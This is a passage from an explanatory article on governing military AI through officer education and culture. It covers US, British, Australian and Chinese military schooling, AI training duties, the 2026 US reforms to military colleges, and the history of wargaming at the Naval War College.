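# Governing military AI through officer education and military culture

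## What military education and officer culture are, and how they could govern AI

Professional military education (PME) is the schooling that officers receive at set points in their careers, from the academy that trains civilians to be lieutenants to the war college that prepares colonels to advise on strategy. Officer culture is the set of beliefs, habits and rewards that officers share and pass on, written down or not. A captain learns from it which risks earn praise and what happens to people who halt an exercise over a safety concern. Armed forces have long relied on both to shape how officers use force; the United States has run a war college since 1884.

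Armed forces are now fielding artificial intelligence (AI) that proposes targets, steers weapons and drafts staff papers. Governance of military AI means everything that guides and limits how they adopt and use it, including law, orders, training, norms and inspection. Oversight is the narrower job of checking a system or its use, with the power to stop or correct it. Officers already do much of this because they are present when AI is used. It is an open question how well their education and culture can prepare them to adopt AI where it works, distrust it where it fails, and stop it when its use would be unlawful or reckless.

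### The ladder of schools

Most large armed forces educate their officers in stages. A British army officer may attend Sandhurst as a cadet, the staff college at Shrivenham as a major and, if promoted far enough, the Royal College of Defence Studies in London. The American system is larger, and its rules are public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Officer Professional Military Education Policy* (2024), an instruction from the country's most senior officers, divides the system into five levels, each corresponding to a band of ranks. As officers rise, the emphasis moves through what doctrine calls the levels of war, from tactical (battles and engagements) to operational (whole campaigns) to strategic (the use of force for national ends).

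| Stage | Army or air force rank | Usual length | What it prepares an officer to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-commissioning: academy, university programme or officer candidate school | Cadet or candidate | Four years at an academy | Enter a service as a junior officer |
| Primary: branch and specialty schools | Second lieutenant to captain | Varies; six weeks at the Air Force's Squadron Officer School | Do a specialist job at the tactical level |
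| Intermediate: staff college | Major | Ten months | Plan and conduct campaigns |
| Senior: war college | Lieutenant colonel or colonel | Ten months | Develop and carry out strategy |
| General officer: the CAPSTONE course and others | Brigadier general and above | Short courses | Lead across services, agencies and allies |

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's undated draft *Professional Military Education Policy*, candidates learn the basics of leadership, ethics, history and relations between soldiers and civilian government before commissioning, and the branch schools continue with several of these subjects. Wadle and Venable, who both work inside the military education system, write in *Breadth or Depth* (2025) that officers typically reach staff college after about 13 years of service and war college after about 20. Any teaching about AI at those two levels has to fit alongside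 the four main areas the courses cover: military history and theory, international relations, leadership, and joint planning (planning that involves more than one service).

Schools also pass on culture deliberately. Students at the US academies live in barracks, wear uniforms and complete about six weeks of basic training before their first academic year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. At the individual services' war colleges, the Joint Chiefs of Staff limit officers from the host's own military department to 60 percent of the student body, and they want all three departments represented in every seminar. They call the intended effect "acculturation", a change in how people think and behave through continuous contact with people from other cultures.

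About seven years separate staff college from war college, an awkwardly long gap when a technology is changing fast. A major who finished staff college in the summer of 2025 left before the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial language models, that December, and would not normally take another residential course until about 2032. Many such majors never will, because staff college graduates are not guaranteed a war college place. The Army War College teaches about 384 students a year in residence and enrols about 482 each summer in a two-year distance programme. A compulsory non-resident course between the two levels may narrow the gap. The Department of War (the name the US Department of Defense has used for itself since September 2025) ordered this course, among other reforms, in November 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pete Hegseth Orders Professional Military Education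 Reforms*.

### Education and training

Armed forces distinguish education, which develops judgement, from training, which builds skill through drill. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Officer Professional Military Education Policy* (2015), since replaced by later versions, defined education in terms of general bodies of knowledge and "habits of mind", including comfort with uncertainty and the ability to reason about problems without a clear structure. It defined training as teaching people to perform specific functions and tasks. In *Doing and Thinking*, Bell (2022) gives stripping a rifle and entering data in a spreadsheet as examples of training, and learning theories of war or the causes and effects in the Second World War as examples of education.

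Bell then imagines three officers facing a drug cartel that is stepping up its violence on the US border with Mexico. The officer with only training sees two options, to use every weapon available or to give way. The officer with only education can recall the theorists but cannot organise people and tasks into a response. Only the third, who has both, can use the force at hand to manage the escalation. The case is invented, so it isn't evidence about real officers, but it applies fairly well to AI. Training can teach a lieutenant to read a target-recognition display and report a fault. But if the manufacturer measured the system's accuracy over open desert and the lieutenant is looking at a crowded port in fog, it takes judgement to decide whether that measurement still applies. A checklist will include that question only if its writer anticipated such conditions.

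Education and training are distinct on paper, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged in 2015 that virtually all military schools combine them. Schools probably need to do so for AI, because an officer who understands why a system fails but has never practised overriding it may be too slow when there are only seconds to decide.

### Three kinds of military AI

Officers meet AI in three main forms, and the human decision falls at a different point in each.

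A decision-support system is software that recommends an identification, target or plan, which a person then accepts or rejects. The best-known example is the American Maven Smart System, which helps military staff find possible targets in drone video and other data. The person can err by accepting a bad recommendation or rejecting a good one.

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it, has been able to do this for decades. Because judgement after launch comes too late, whoever launches the drone must decide beforehand where to send it and for how long, and consider what else in the area might emit a similar signal.

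Language models, which produce text and code on request, help with staff work, the planning and paperwork that surround command. One example is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for these models. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that it began with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model on 31 August 2026. The models are approved for use with sensitive but unclassified material. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* lists possible uses that include reconciling supply updates, drafting transport requirements and coordinating disaster response. Earlier in the year, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, users praised the portal for help with memos, slides and award packages, while some officials worried about false output and leaks. Use has spread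 quickly. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports that the portal had 1.7 million users in its first nine months, out of some 3 million personnel, and that by late September a senior official counted more than 2 million in a single week.

Far more officers will use language models than will ever launch a Harpy. These models look the least dangerous of the three, but a commander may send a convoy down a road because of a made-up figure in a supply estimate.

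### Why govern through the profession

The case for relying on officers is that rules and outside oversight have limits. The law of war requires those who plan an attack to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, but it does not specify how high a confidence score an AI recommendation needs at night when one of two cameras is broken. Nobody could write a rule for every such combination of machine, place and enemy. Legislators, courts and inspectors can examine a system before it enters service or a strike after it has happened, but they cannot supervise 2 million users as they work, and secrecy keeps most of them out of the rooms where staffs choose targets. Officers are present when the recommendation appears, and they have the authority to order an attack, delay it or call it off.

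In a dispute with the Pentagon, Vincent recounts, the AI company Anthropic wanted contract terms that would keep its models out of mass surveillance of Americans and out of lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded to be free to use whatever it bought for "lawful purposes", and early in 2026 it designated the company a supply-chain risk. In late August a federal judge ruled the department's actions illegal. Whatever a supplier can or cannot write into a contract, a "lawful purposes" standard requires someone to judge whether each use is lawful. In the field, that person is usually an officer, advised by a military lawyer if there is time.

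*Trusting AI* (Pfaff 2023) argues that relying on AI could weaken the military's standing as a profession. Most AI expertise is in industry and universities, and almost everyone in uniform will need some of it, whereas the expertise behind the American atomic bomb was inside the defence establishment and a few specialists could handle it. Officers who hand functions to a machine whose output they cannot explain also hand some of their authority to people outside the profession, and the public may trust them less as a result. Pfaff proposes making knowledge of AI and data science part of the military's own expertise. The same facts can also be read more pessimistically, as showing that until officers have that knowledge, they lack the expertise that would justify leaving the governance of military AI to them.

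### Huntington, Janowitz and the trouble with self-policing

This difficulty bears on the two classic accounts of what makes officers a profession. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that officers are professionals like doctors and lawyers. They have expertise in the management of violence, owe a responsibility to the society they serve, and form a distinct body that sets and enforces its own standards. On this basis he proposed a bargain called objective control, in which civilians decide what the armed forces are for and leave officers to run military affairs, while officers obey and stay out of politics. Applied to AI, the bargain would let officers decide how far to trust a targeting system, within the policy civilians set.

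In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), the sociologist Morris Janowitz doubted that anyone could separate a purely military sphere from politics and civilian life. Nuclear weapons had given military choices serious political consequences, and much military work was coming to resemble civilian technical and managerial work. Janowitz wanted a "constabulary" force that was always ready to act, committed to the minimum use of force, and sought stable international relations rather than victory. Its officers would need close ties to civilian society and an understanding of politics. His model seems the better fit for AI, at least in that most of the engineers are civilians and one misjudged strike can become an international incident.

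Future officers do not fit either account neatly. *Huntington, Janowitz, or None of the Above* (2020) reports a survey of 1,470 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The survey included a list experiment, a method for asking sensitive questions in which respondents say only how many items on a list they agree with, and researchers compare the totals from lists with and without the sensitive item. The cadets showed only limited adherence to a pure Huntington model. Their commitment to professional norms was selective and superficial, and it largely followed their party preferences. A significant number put following orders ahead of upholding democratic traditions, which is close to what Janowitz feared. Cadets are still being socialised as officers, and their survey answers may not match their conduct. But if norms about democracy take hold this unevenly at an institution that exists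 partly to instil them, norms about software are unlikely to take hold just because they are on a syllabus.

Critics have long complained that professions that police themselves protect their own members. The officers who investigate a bad strike may have served with the person who ordered it, or championed the AI system that proposed it. Blaming a tired operator does them little harm, but blaming the system could get their programme cancelled. Defenders of self-regulation reply that a professional can fool outsiders more easily than colleagues, and that a profession has its own reasons to expel people who disgrace it. This reply is weaker for AI, because the colleagues may not understand the system either. It seems reasonable to rely on education and culture for decisions that outsiders cannot review in time, provided that outsiders can still examine the records afterwards.

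### From the classroom to the power to stop

The Joint Chiefs of Staff want leaders who respond to surprise and make ethical decisions, but they concede that such attributes are "not achievable through education alone". In a hearing on officer education, a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives likewise worked from a general model of development that combined schooling with training, experience, mentoring and self-development. The contribution of schooling is also hard to isolate. Wadle and Venable point out that historians still disagree about whether it helped the United States win the Second World War.

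Several things therefore have to happen before a lesson about AI changes what officers do. A simple example is the lesson that a system's measured accuracy holds only in conditions like those of the test. Someone has to teach it to a major at staff college, and the major has to remember it years later, after several postings and many versions of the software. The unit has to practise comparing current conditions with the test conditions, so that the whole staff does it routinely and the check does not depend on one thoughtful person. Commanders and promotion boards have to reward officers who slow down to check, or at least not punish them. The force has to correct the lesson when experience shows that it was wrong or is out of date. The officer also needs the authority to stop the system, and some confidence that using that authority is part of the job.

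A failure in any one of these conditions can undo the others. Rewards have been a problem before. The encyclopedia entry *Education, Military* describes officers, particularly in the navy, who regard formal schooling as a waste of time, and lower selection rates for those who spend "too much" of a career attending or teaching in schools. A force with those habits could teach officers about AI very well and then fail to promote them. Different people also control different conditions. A college can rewrite its syllabus in a year, but it does not run the promotion boards, and an officer's power to stop a weapon depends on orders from above and sometimes on whether the designers built in a way to stop it.

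## Setting what officers must know about AI and getting it into the schools

Before a college can rewrite its syllabus, somebody has to decide what officers should be able to do with AI. Governments have started to do this, but mostly in policies about weapons and hardly at all in policies about schools. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding set of commitments that more than 50 countries have endorsed. Under the declaration, states should ensure that all people who use military AI systems or approve their use are "trained so they sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The training is meant to help them judge each use in its context and resist automation bias, which is following a machine's advice even when the available evidence shows it is wrong.

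The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires training that gives operators and commanders an understanding of the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy in realistic operational conditions", including what an enemy might do to disrupt it. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a broader directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024, which covers staff software as well as weapons. It puts into practice an earlier ethical principle that AI systems and their outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and it requires defence organisations to name a Responsible AI Senior Officer who is accountable for how they apply the directive.

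These duties don't amount to a syllabus, because "sufficiently" and "appropriately" leave the standard open. A force could give its officers a one-hour class on neural networks and record them all as trained. An examiner needs observable tasks that an officer can pass or fail. The table shows one way to derive such tasks from the duties.

| Duty | Ability it implies | How a school could test it |
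|---|---|---|
| Understand a system's limits (Political Declaration) | Spot where today's conditions differ from those of the system's trials | Hand over a trial report and a mission brief that conflict in several places, and count how many conflicts the officer finds |
| Resist automation bias (Political Declaration) | Reject wrong recommendations and still accept right ones | Run an exercise with planted errors and score both kinds of mistake |
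| Understand autonomy under enemy action (Directive 3000.09) | Recognise jamming, decoys and corrupted data | Let an opposing team feed in false signals without warning |
| Understand outputs (JSP 936) | Explain to a commander what a confidence score does and does not mean | Hold a short oral briefing with hostile questions |
| Approve a use with judgement (all three) | Set limits on area, time and targets, and say when to stop | Have a lawyer and an engineer mark a written order |

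The test for automation bias has to score both accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting correct ones, because otherwise an officer who rejected every recommendation would pass. The abilities should also be taught in different places. Comparing a trial report with a mission is much the same task for any system, so a staff college can teach it once and expect the skill to last. Recognising a jammed sensor depends on the sensor, and a major who learned it in the classroom would probably have to relearn it for the next model, so it is better taught in branch schools and units.

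### Who needs to know what

In the defence authorisation act for 2020, Congress ordered a strategy for educating service members about AI. The act named nine subjects, among them AI design, coding, ethics, bias and the technology's weaknesses, but beyond a reference to "relevant occupation fields" it did not specify who should study them. That left the Pentagon to decide which subjects to teach to whom, since a lieutenant flying a drone, a colonel approving targets and a general buying the software need to know different things. Williams (2020), in *A DOD Education Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that every officer should be taught about AI. Williams, an Air Force major, had noticed a "say-do" gap between what senior leaders said about AI's importance and what the schools were teaching. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy predicted that AI would transform every industry, yet it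 neither required nor recommended any AI teaching in military education.

Williams used a model of the AI workforce that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, developed with two Pentagon organisations. The model separates the people who build and install AI from the much larger number who use it, lead its users or buy it. Most officers fall into three of its categories. An end user, such as an F-35 pilot, must be able to operate the system. A "non-technical tactical leader", such as a battalion commander, also needs a basic understanding of how the AI makes decisions in its setting and what causes its errors. A "non-technical strategic leader", such as the head of US Central Command, needs to know how AI systems are developed and what ethical problems they raise. The requirements for tactical leaders are the closest to the abilities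 in the table above, and they apply to officers at about the point in their careers when they leave staff college.

In September 2020, the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center published the strategy that Congress wanted. It used a similar scheme, with six groups named for what people do with AI: Lead, Drive, Create, Embed, Facilitate and Employ. Senior decision-makers belong to Lead, and anyone who uses AI in daily work belongs to Employ. The other four groups run the programmes, build the tools and get them working in units. Sorting by role saves a lot of teaching, since a supply officer doesn't need to write a neural network. But it suits officers less well than technicians, because officers change groups. A captain who uses a targeting tool may approve its use as a colonel and decide whether to buy its successor as a general, so one course early on won't cover a career.

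The strategy had modest influence. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the Center into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in December 2023 that the department still had not formally defined or identified its AI workforce. Without knowing how many people are in each group, the department would find it hard to plan courses for them. It has made more use of the idea of roles for specialists. Its framework for the cyber workforce now includes jobs such as AI test and evaluation specialist, each with a list of skills. The department did not announce until November 2026 that it would write a common standard for war college graduates.

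### Who controls a curriculum

Progress has been slow partly because nobody fully controls what an American staff college teaches. Congress sets by law the minimum subjects that joint education must cover, and it can add to them. Much of the present system of joint requirements comes from the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which pushed the services to work together. The Joint Chiefs of Staff turn the law into an education policy and inspect the joint programmes against it. The services own most of the colleges, choose their commandants and decide which officers attend. The civilian bodies that accredit ordinary American universities also review the military colleges that award master's degrees. Faculty write the lessons and choose the readings, so they have much influence over what is taught.

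This system covers AI only in general terms. *CJCSI 1800.01G*, the 2024 version of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's education policy, requires all joint programmes to cover "disruptive technology", along with threat doctrine, the changing character of war and the current concept for joint operations. A college could meet the technology requirement with a seminar on hypersonic missiles, or with a lecture on drones that doesn't mention how classifiers fail.

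Teaching officers more about AI takes class time, and faculty already feel short of it. *The Urgency of Warfighting Renewal* (Marcell, McAlpine et al., 2025) complains that schools face a growing number of outside requirements that have little to do with fighting, and gives climate security and diversity as examples. Few people would say that AI has little to do with fighting, but the instruction to teach it also comes from outside and adds to what must be taught in the same ten months. Adding AI to the core course means removing something that another department teaches and another office requires.

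A commandant can avoid most of this by starting with an elective, which displaces nothing compulsory and needs only a few willing teachers. A core lesson needs many more. The Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, teaches a resident class of 1,000 to 1,200 officers, usually in groups of 16, so a lesson for everyone means teaching some 60 to 75 groups. The instructors mostly trained as historians, planners or logisticians and would have to learn the subject before teaching it.

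### The Army staff college's AI elective

In the 2026 academic year, two lieutenant colonels on the Leavenworth faculty, Timothy Williams and Anthony Joyce, noticed that students were using AI with very uneven skill and wrote a 48-hour elective called AI Basics. According to DVIDS's *Beyond the basic rifleman* (2026), an article from the military's own news service, students first learn how large language models work, including what tokens are (the fragments of text a model processes) and how a model takes in data. They then build an AI agent, a program that carries out a task with some independence, to solve a problem for the unit they will join next.

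The course drew 130 students, or 11 to 13 percent of a class of 1,000 to 1,200. They included chaplains, medical officers, military police and officers from allied countries, and nearly two thirds had little or no experience using AI in operations. Together they received 6,240 hours of teaching. The same hours spread evenly over the whole class would have given each officer about five or six, less than a working day in ten months.

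Joyce expects the number of graduates who leave with AI proficiency to nearly triple in the next academic year, to a little over a third of the class. The college also plans to move some of the elective's opening material into the first lessons of the core course, which everyone takes. Electives usually change a curriculum this way, by showing that the material can be taught and producing lessons that others can reuse. The move into the core course matters more than the increase in proficient graduates, because officers who volunteer for the elective would probably have taught themselves something about AI anyway.

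The elective teaches officers useful things but covers only part of the list of duties. On the first day the instructors asked how many students knew how their rifle worked, and told them that AI was "just another weapon system". Soldiers learn to strip a rifle so that they know what to do when it malfunctions, and they can tell that it has jammed because it stops firing. The comparison is good for teaching, but a language model's errors are harder to notice, because a model that has invented a fuel figure goes on producing fluent text. Most of the elective, as DVIDS describes it, is about building AI tools. A Zambian lieutenant colonel built a system to help soldiers understand doctrine and military information, and an American civil affairs major built an agent to handle the growing amount of data that small detachments collect, and will take it to a battalion. Officers who have built an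 agent have probably watched it fail, which is useful experience. The article does not describe any practice in refusing a recommended target, and language models are the only kind of AI it covers.

The agents also create an oversight problem. The instructors call their graduates "Soldier developers" and hope they will spread cheap software through the force. The 130 officers will arrive at new units with software they wrote on a short course, and most will move on after two or three years. Someone will have to test these tools, maintain them and decide when to switch them off. These are management tasks, and teaching them would be a sensible addition to the 48 hours.

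### The memorandum of 9 November 2026

While Leavenworth was building its own course, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth was changing officer education from the top. In February 2026 he ended some graduate fellowships and certificate programmes for officers at civilian universities, starting in the 2026–27 academic year (Parnell, 2026, *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman Sean Parnell*). On 12 March he ordered a 90-day review of the war colleges (Department of War, 2026, *Strengthening the Effectiveness of Our Senior Service Colleges*). He wanted standards that "align to the priorities of the President" and leaders able to think critically, "free of bias and influence", but the order does not explain how a college should reconcile the two. It also does not mention AI, although the Department of War (2026) had issued a strategy in January for speeding up AI's adoption across the force. The department's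 announcement, *Task Force to Ensure Senior Service Colleges Focus on Building Warfighters*, presented the review as a way to produce warfighters and not "social justice warriors".

The results came in a memorandum of 9 November, which Hegseth announced to about 700 students and faculty at the Naval War College in Rhode Island. *Pete Hegseth Orders Military Education Overhaul as Impeachment Looms* (Parry, 2026) gives its title as *Reforming Professional Military Education to Forge Warfighters and Secure Victory*. *Hegseth to cut civilians from military service colleges, wants focus on 'victory'* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the memorandum contains 33 directives, which Hegseth declared effective immediately. They cover the war colleges and the staff colleges, though some apply to only one of the two.

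The department will set common AI competencies and educational objectives for war college graduates, ExecutiveGov reports. The Joint Chiefs of Staff must create PME 1.5, a new non-resident course between staff college and war college. It will cover algorithmic warfare, the worldwide allocation of forces, campaign design and supply under attack, and officers must complete it to qualify for a resident place at a war college. The schools will also get secure environments for experimenting with new AI tools, according to *Hegseth orders military education overhaul targeting 'ideological distractions'* in The Post Millennial, a conservative news site.

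Of these, PME 1.5 may be the most important. It reaches officers after they have left staff college, and ambitious officers will take it because it is a condition of entry to something they want. Its weakness is that it is a distance course, which can easily test knowledge but can't easily run an exercise with planted errors for a major studying alone. The department has promised competencies but not yet written them. If it writes them as topics ("understands machine learning"), colleges will be able to meet them with lectures, but if it writes them as things officers can do, someone will have to build tests for them.

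The memorandum also changes how the colleges grade. From the 2027–28 academic year, most of a student's final mark must come from individually assessed exercises, written work and examinations, with less weight on seminar participation. A standard end-of-course wargame or comprehensive examination will count heavily towards class standing, and schools must have it fully in place before 2028–29. In the speech, Hegseth also announced that AI-assisted wargames will replace the written thesis as the main final project, according to AND Magazine's *Pete Hegseth Address At U.S. Naval War College*. The thesis ran to about 80 pages. Students will now also defend their decisions before an oral board. Hegseth did not give cheating as a reason, but a college that wants to know what an officer can do without a language model has good reason to prefer an oral board to a document written at home.

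New civilian faculty at the war colleges will work on renewable three-year contracts and cannot earn tenure. Renewal will depend on their teaching and on research that serves defence priorities. Most full-time faculty must have a military or defence background. Each college will also create "Warfighter Chairs" for lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents who have finished an operational command within the past 24 months. The Los Angeles Times' *Military academies won't give tenure to civilian faculty, Hegseth says* (2026) reports that Hegseth had already stopped granting tenure to civilians at the service academies around the start of October. At the Naval Academy, civilians make up roughly half of the 600 faculty.

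These rules could both help and hurt AI teaching. A recent battalion commander has probably worked with the current tools and can describe what they did in the field, which few professors can. Short contracts would let a college replace an instructor whose knowledge is out of date, and the rule about backgrounds counts service as a defence civilian, so an engineer from an Air Force laboratory would qualify. But a good machine-learning researcher has better-paid offers elsewhere, and job security was one of the few attractions a military college could offer. Someone whose contract is up for renewal may also hesitate to publish research showing that a favoured system performs badly, and officers need to hear such findings.

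Hegseth also wants an alternative to the accrediting bodies, and Bloomberg reports that Anthony Tata, the under secretary responsible for personnel, must look for one. The memorandum leaves existing accreditation in place for now. In the speech, Hegseth accused some at the Naval War College of hiding behind tenure and accreditation rules to wait out the president's term. An accreditor checks, among other things, whether a college can show that its students learn what it says they learn, and whether its teachers have a say in academic matters. A military body could do the first check, perhaps better, because its inspectors could enter classified classrooms. The second check would be harder if the body answered to the officials who give the colleges their orders.

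These changes will take time to reach students. Departments have between 90 and 270 days to report progress, depending on the task, so the last reports are due in early August 2027. If the competencies are ready by then, the first class to study under them for a full year will graduate in mid-2028. Hegseth may no longer be in office. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, is preparing to push articles of impeachment with the House Democratic leader's backing, and Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. A successor could withdraw the memorandum by issuing another. Changes that the Joint Chiefs have written into their own education policy by then would be more likely to last, as would lessons that the faculty have found worth teaching.

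### The argument over the reforms

The Pentagon's case rests on what Hegseth calls "academic drift", a slide from preparing for combat towards theory and ideology. In the speech, he complained that the colleges' mission statements do not contain the word "win" and that the colleges avoid examining the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan closely. The public evidence for this drift is thin. The memorandum names no course or instructor as an example of ideological distraction, as The Post Millennial acknowledges. Some of its contents also fit poorly with the rhetoric. Ethics teaching must rest on constitutional principles and officers' legal obligations, and students will study cases about the limits of military power. An officer who may one day have to refuse to use a targeting system needs to understand both those obligations and those limits.

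Three months earlier, Jensen and Tracy (2026) made a more careful argument for reform from inside the system. *The Next School of War* describes changes at Marine Corps University, where Brigadier General Matthew Tracy is president. They think that students spend too long on Thucydides and the American Civil War and too little on modern war plans, and that seminars about strategy have lost touch with the technical reality of war. A profession begins to give up its expertise, they argue, when it neglects the means of war. They would have students spend more time in secure rooms, with a classified curriculum, advanced wargames and experiments with AI. Seminars on history and international relations would remain, but the conduct of war would be the main effort.

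The case for secure rooms is especially strong for AI, because forces keep a system's measured error rates and the tricks that fool it secret. Officers who study only in open classrooms will learn that AI in general can fail, but may never see how often the system they will use has failed. However, Jensen and Tracy are describing their own programme, and they offer no measurements of whether its graduates make better decisions. Secrecy also excludes international students and outside scholars, who are often best placed to question what the rest of the class assumes.

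Pollock (2026), in *The military needs strategic thinkers, not just operators*, objects that Hegseth's reforms miss the purpose of military education, which is learning to deter conflict and to turn military power into lasting political advantage. Duplessis (2026), in *Military Senior Service Colleges Require Reform*, had accepted in March that the senior service colleges needed to change, but defended critical thinking and the habit of challenging assumptions. The department had just cut ties with 22 academic institutions, which looks like a particular problem for AI because so much of the expertise is in universities. Eric Merriam, a former professor at the Air Force Academy, told the Los Angeles Times that the end of tenure there was a "retrenchment". Wadle and Venable show that the quarrel is an old one. In 1981 the editors of the Army's journal *Parameters* reprinted an essay on military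 history because the subject was "much in the air".

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Educating for Joint Warfighting* offers the critics some unexpected support. It opens with the example of 1914, when Europe's generals had decades of experience in colonial campaigns and found almost all of it irrelevant. Senior American officers in the Second World War had seen little or no combat, but they had studied. If the example holds, it is a reason not to rely too heavily on recent commanders to teach a technology that may be quite different by the next war.

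On AI, the two camps are closer than they sound. Deciding whether a classifier tested in the desert will work in a port is a technical judgement, and practice with real data improves it more than a seminar on grand strategy would. Deciding whether to accept a small chance of hitting a neutral ship requires some idea of how the neutral country would respond, which is the kind of question Pollock wants officers to study. Hegseth seems to have the stronger argument on assessment, because an officer can talk well in a seminar about human judgement and still accept every recommendation on the screen, and only an individual test will reveal this. The new rules on faculty are harder to defend, because they make it more difficult to hire the people who could write that test.

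### Britain, Australia and China

Fewer bodies control the curriculum in Britain. Parliament does not list staff college subjects in law, so the Ministry of Defence could add AI to the core course at Shrivenham without legislation. The problem is more a lack of skills and urgency. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee reported that the ministry too often treated AI as a novelty, and pressed it to close the gap in digital expertise. The government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a Digital Warfighter group of specialists who would deploy alongside conventional forces. This may bring expertise into the field faster than a new syllabus would, but other officers might then leave AI to the specialists, even though under JSP 936 people who use a system's outputs should understand them.

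Major General Mick Ryan, then head of the Australian Defence College, was an early advocate of AI education, and Williams cited him in 2020 in support of teaching the basics across the force. Since December 2025, the second version of the Australian government's policy on responsible AI has made AI training compulsory for staff in civilian agencies, but it does not apply to the defence portfolio, so the armed forces have to set their own standard. Australia has a much smaller officer corps than the United States and a single joint college in Canberra for mid-career and senior officers, so a handful of good instructors could probably reach most of a year's intake. With so few instructors, however, two resignations could end the course.

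China's leaders have a more basic worry about the officers themselves. For about a decade, Chinese military newspapers have repeated a formula known as the "five incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. This self-criticism has a political purpose and isn't a measurement of officers' ability, but few armed forces describe their own officers so harshly in print. As part of the response, the defence ministry announced three new military academies in May 2025, including one for the Information Support Force, which runs the military's networks.

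The Chinese Communist Party decides what else officers have to learn. The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Party, not the state, and political commissars share authority with commanders at most levels. Timothy Heath of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, argued in January 2025 that the army's first task is to keep the Party in power, and said political topics take up as much as 40 percent of training time. A year later, after a long series of purges, the Party placed its most senior general, Zhang Youxia, under investigation.

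Leaders who doubt their officers' competence and loyalty have an obvious reason to like software that recommends decisions. But weak officers are the least able to notice when the software is wrong. A colonel who does notice may still think it safer to follow the software where a commissar shares command and generals disappear into investigations, particularly if the Party has praised it.

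## Teaching judgement with wargames and with AI in the classroom

An officer who has never seen a recommendation go wrong has little reason to doubt the next one. Officers get few chances to see this happen in peacetime, so armed forces create their own, and wargames are their oldest way of doing so. Sabin (2021) cites the American expert Peter Perla, who defines a wargame as a representation of conflict in which people make decisions and "respond to the consequences of those decisions". Students are probably more likely to remember that fleets run out of fuel if their own carriers stop short of the battle, in front of 15 classmates, than if they hear it in a lecture.

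### How a wargame teaches

War Room's *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (2025) describes Pacific Strategy, a game at the Army War College. One team of students commands American forces and another commands Chinese forces in a war that begins after Taiwan declares independence. The first day covers a six-month crisis, the second covers two months of invasion and response, and the third covers 72 hours of fighting. At the start of each turn, the faculty hand out an intelligence report and orders from higher command. Students have an hour to decide where to search for the enemy, and the map then shows them only the units they would plausibly have found. They write a plan, usually five to ten pages long, draw their moves and brief the faculty for 30 minutes. The faculty, acting as umpires, compare the two plans, decide what happens and report the results, and the next turn starts from there.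 The game ends with a review of what each side did.

In a wargame, students have to make decisions before they know the outcome, against people who are trying to beat them, and then live with the result. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), members of the Naval War College's wargaming department, think in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* that the value lies mostly in what players say to each other when a carrier sinks or a plan fails, and much less in the precision of the umpires' arithmetic.

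Umpires still matter greatly. In the early Prussian game of Kriegsspiel, they looked up results in tables, which was consistent but so slow that officers resisted playing. Later Prussians invented "free" Kriegsspiel, in which an experienced umpire decides the results. This was faster, but some complained that nobody in their unit knew how to run it properly. Colleges have the same problem today. According to *Wargaming in PME*, the successes come from instructors and Marine leaders who were already wargamers, and most instructors are not. Bad umpiring can also teach false lessons. If the rules understate enemy missiles, for example, the winners will come away overconfident.

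### Newport and Maxwell Field

Two American schools tried to think through air power between the world wars, and one did much better than the other.

The Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, played well over a hundred campaign games against "Orange", the code name for Japan, between 1919 and 1941. Officers moved model ships across a floor and umpires rolled dice. Before the Navy had a modern carrier, officers learned from the games that a carrier's striking power depended heavily on how many aircraft it could launch at once, and that the side that struck first could cripple the other in minutes. Joseph Reeves, who taught tactics at the college in the mid-1920s, then took command of the battle fleet's aircraft and tested the idea on the *Langley*, a converted coal ship, roughly tripling the number of aircraft it operated. In the fleet's annual exercise of January 1929, Reeves sent the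 carrier *Saratoga* away from the battleships to make a surprise raid on the Panama Canal. The umpires credited the raid but also ruled the *Saratoga* sunk, so the Navy learned that carriers could strike alone and that they were easy to lose.

The college's games can fairly be said to have prepared officers for many of the problems they later faced in the war, and trials at sea corrected some of the games' assumptions. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, went further and later told the college that because of its games "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze attacks. Compton and colleagues quote the remark as evidence of what simple games can do, but it was a guest's compliment and an overstatement. Japanese long-range torpedoes and skill at night fighting surprised the Navy badly off Guadalcanal in 1942. *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026),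 from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats the victory at Midway as a result of the games, but codebreaking and luck also contributed a lot.

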